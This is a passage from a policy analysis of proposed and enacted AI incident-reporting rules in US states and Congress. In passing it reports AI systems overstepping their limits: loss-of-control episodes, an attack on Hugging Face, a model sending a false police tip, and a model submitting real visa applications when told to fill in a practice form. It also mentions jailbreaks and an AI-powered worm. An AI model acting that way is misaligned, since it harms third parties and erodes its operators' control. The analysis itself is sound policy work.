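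This trigger would also exclude near misses, which researchers often count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. But that definition would cover nearly every blocked request for malicious code, because the request could have caused harm if the developer had not blocked it.

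The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would limit the number of reportable attacks. One of its reporting triggers covers dangers to national security or public safety that were avoided only because of circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's actions or a user's lack of skill. Suppose an attacker's agent reaches the controls of a power station. The developer would probably have to report the attack if the station's engineers disconnected the agent just in time, but not if the developer's own filter stopped it.

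That rule focuses on cases where the safeguards failed, which officials most need to hear about. But officials would not learn about attacks that safeguards stop, so they could not tell whether attackers were trying more often. Quarterly totals of stopped attacks would fill that gap. The bill would also let the responsible cabinet secretary add reporting triggers by regulation, as Arnold and Llerena recommend.

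None of these options would help much with models that no covered developer runs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The paper calls for independent reporting on such systems, and that reporting could rely on victims and security researchers instead of developers.

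The compute threshold may also exclude more capable models over time. The Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a new model in four years could match one that needs 10^26 operations today with an eighth as many, well below the threshold. A broader definition of an incident would not affect the new model's developer.

### How many reports would arrive?

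The best public figure is Anthropic's count of 832 accounts banned for breaking its cyber rules in about a year. If the company had reported each one as an attempted attack, it would have filed about 16 reports a week. Five companies with similar numbers would have filed about 4,160 a year, or 80 a week.

This estimate is rough, because banned accounts are not the same as attacks, and a company with more users or better detection could find many more accounts to ban. But the number of reports does not look unmanageable. If an official spent two hours on each report, reading all 4,160 would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for roughly five people. Properly investigating even a tenth of them would take far longer.

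Confirmed intrusions should be rarer. If one in ten banned accounts had led to a break-in, which is only an assumption, Anthropic would have reported about 83 break-ins a year. Grouping accounts by attacker would reduce the number further. One report could cover the extortion of 17 organizations, for example.

Requiring developers to report every loss of control could also produce a steady flow of reports, since OpenAI alone has acknowledged more than 80 such episodes. Many may have been minor, but officials might still have noticed a pattern among them before the attack on Hugging Face.

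### Liability, leaks and weak agencies

A company that reports an attack creates evidence about its own conduct. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For instance, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Mandatory reporting would put such dates on record in every case.

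GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences when it reports early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes safe harbors. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

A safe harbor could easily go too far. If reporting an attack protected a company from every claim about it, a careless developer could escape liability by reporting. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. Companies would then have less reason to fear reporting candidly, and a victim such as a hospital could still sue. Companies would have some remaining reason to worry, because a regulator could use the report to guide an investigation.

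Leaks are more dangerous when reports contain more detail. A description of how an attacker got past a model's safeguards is useful to other attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but spies could still steal them. To limit the risk, the developer could first send a short notice identifying only the kind of attack and the harm, then send the technical details after fixing the weakness.

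Arnold and Llerena, however, want governments to share reports with officials who can act on them, with allied countries and, where appropriate, with vulnerable companies and the public. They warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, companies bear the burden of reporting while the public gets little benefit. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but reports protect people only if someone uses them.

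Agency capacity therefore matters as much as the trigger. *Trust but Verify* says the choice of how to triage incident information will help determine how California manages AI risks for years. Cal OES would need staff who can distinguish an urgent intrusion from a routine ban, and clear authority to warn the victim. If the legislature widened the trigger without providing either, it could produce the sludge that the Reason Foundation feared.

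For misuse, the best rule would probably require developers to file a short report on each intrusion they have good reason to believe succeeded, and to report the total number of attempts each quarter. Officials would learn of successful intrusions while there might still be time to help the victim, and they would not have to read hundreds of accounts of failed phishing. Near misses would need a narrower rule, such as the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

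### The federal government's first steps

The Trump administration began building its own reporting system in October 2026. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Congress has not enacted a matching requirement.

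The next day, three agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without being told to and compromises its operator's controls. The guidance covers near misses and applies even when nobody outside the company is affected. In a mild example, one of Anthropic's models was told to complete a practice version of a government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website.

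The guidance does not treat an event as a control incident if an adversary's instructions were the main cause. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to hack a bank, for example, that is not a control incident. The task force's planned process includes jailbreaks, so it could eventually cover more misuse than the guidance does.

### The bills in Congress

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act came closest to a federal version of the state reporting laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Cosponsor Erin Houchin said in a statement from Obernolte's office that incidents like OpenAI's should not stay "behind closed doors".

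The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' four categories of critical safety incident but removes two of their harm requirements. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill also adds cyber weapons to the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a catastrophic risk can arise when a model gives a person help that is not publicly available. Under the July text, the developer might have had to report even the supervised $2 billion theft if the model had written new malware for the gang. The developer would have had a good argument against reporting if the agent had used only familiar tools.

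This would partly restore what California's legislature removed when it deleted the word "assist". But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", and it keeps the states' threshold for a catastrophe. It would still not cover the espionage, extortion or card theft.

Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A report 30 days late could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face attack, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules on containing models.

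Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals published around the start of December. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

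The SAFE AI Act could make officials less dependent on developers' reports about their own agents, because an on-site evaluator might see an agent escape. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could encourage developers to prevent such attacks but, without a safe harbor, also to describe them cautiously. Neither measure targets customers who deliberately direct an attack. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

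Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model from being released.

### Could federal law displace the state duties?

Congress can override state reporting laws, and several proposals in 2026 would have done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version of Obernolte and Trahan's plan. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the July bill would have overridden state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, risk transparency and audits. Its sponsors wanted uniform rules instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

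Under that trade, New York would have lost its power to add reporting rules, but developers across the country would have had to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no injury had occurred.

Opinion in Congress then shifted toward letting states set stronger rules. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to set minimum federal requirements and let states go further. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some, but The Next Web reported in October that the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

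Deciding which law is stronger may be difficult. A federal law might cover more incidents than New York's but allow more time to report them. Unless Congress specified how to compare the two, a developer could argue that the federal law was stronger overall, while New York defended its 72-hour deadline.

None of these proposals is law, and bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The October guidance is voluntary, so it does not displace the state duties. It is also unlikely to qualify as a federal standard that California could accept in place of its own, because it leaves out attacks that an adversary directs. SB 53 covers at least the few such attacks that become catastrophes without human supervision.
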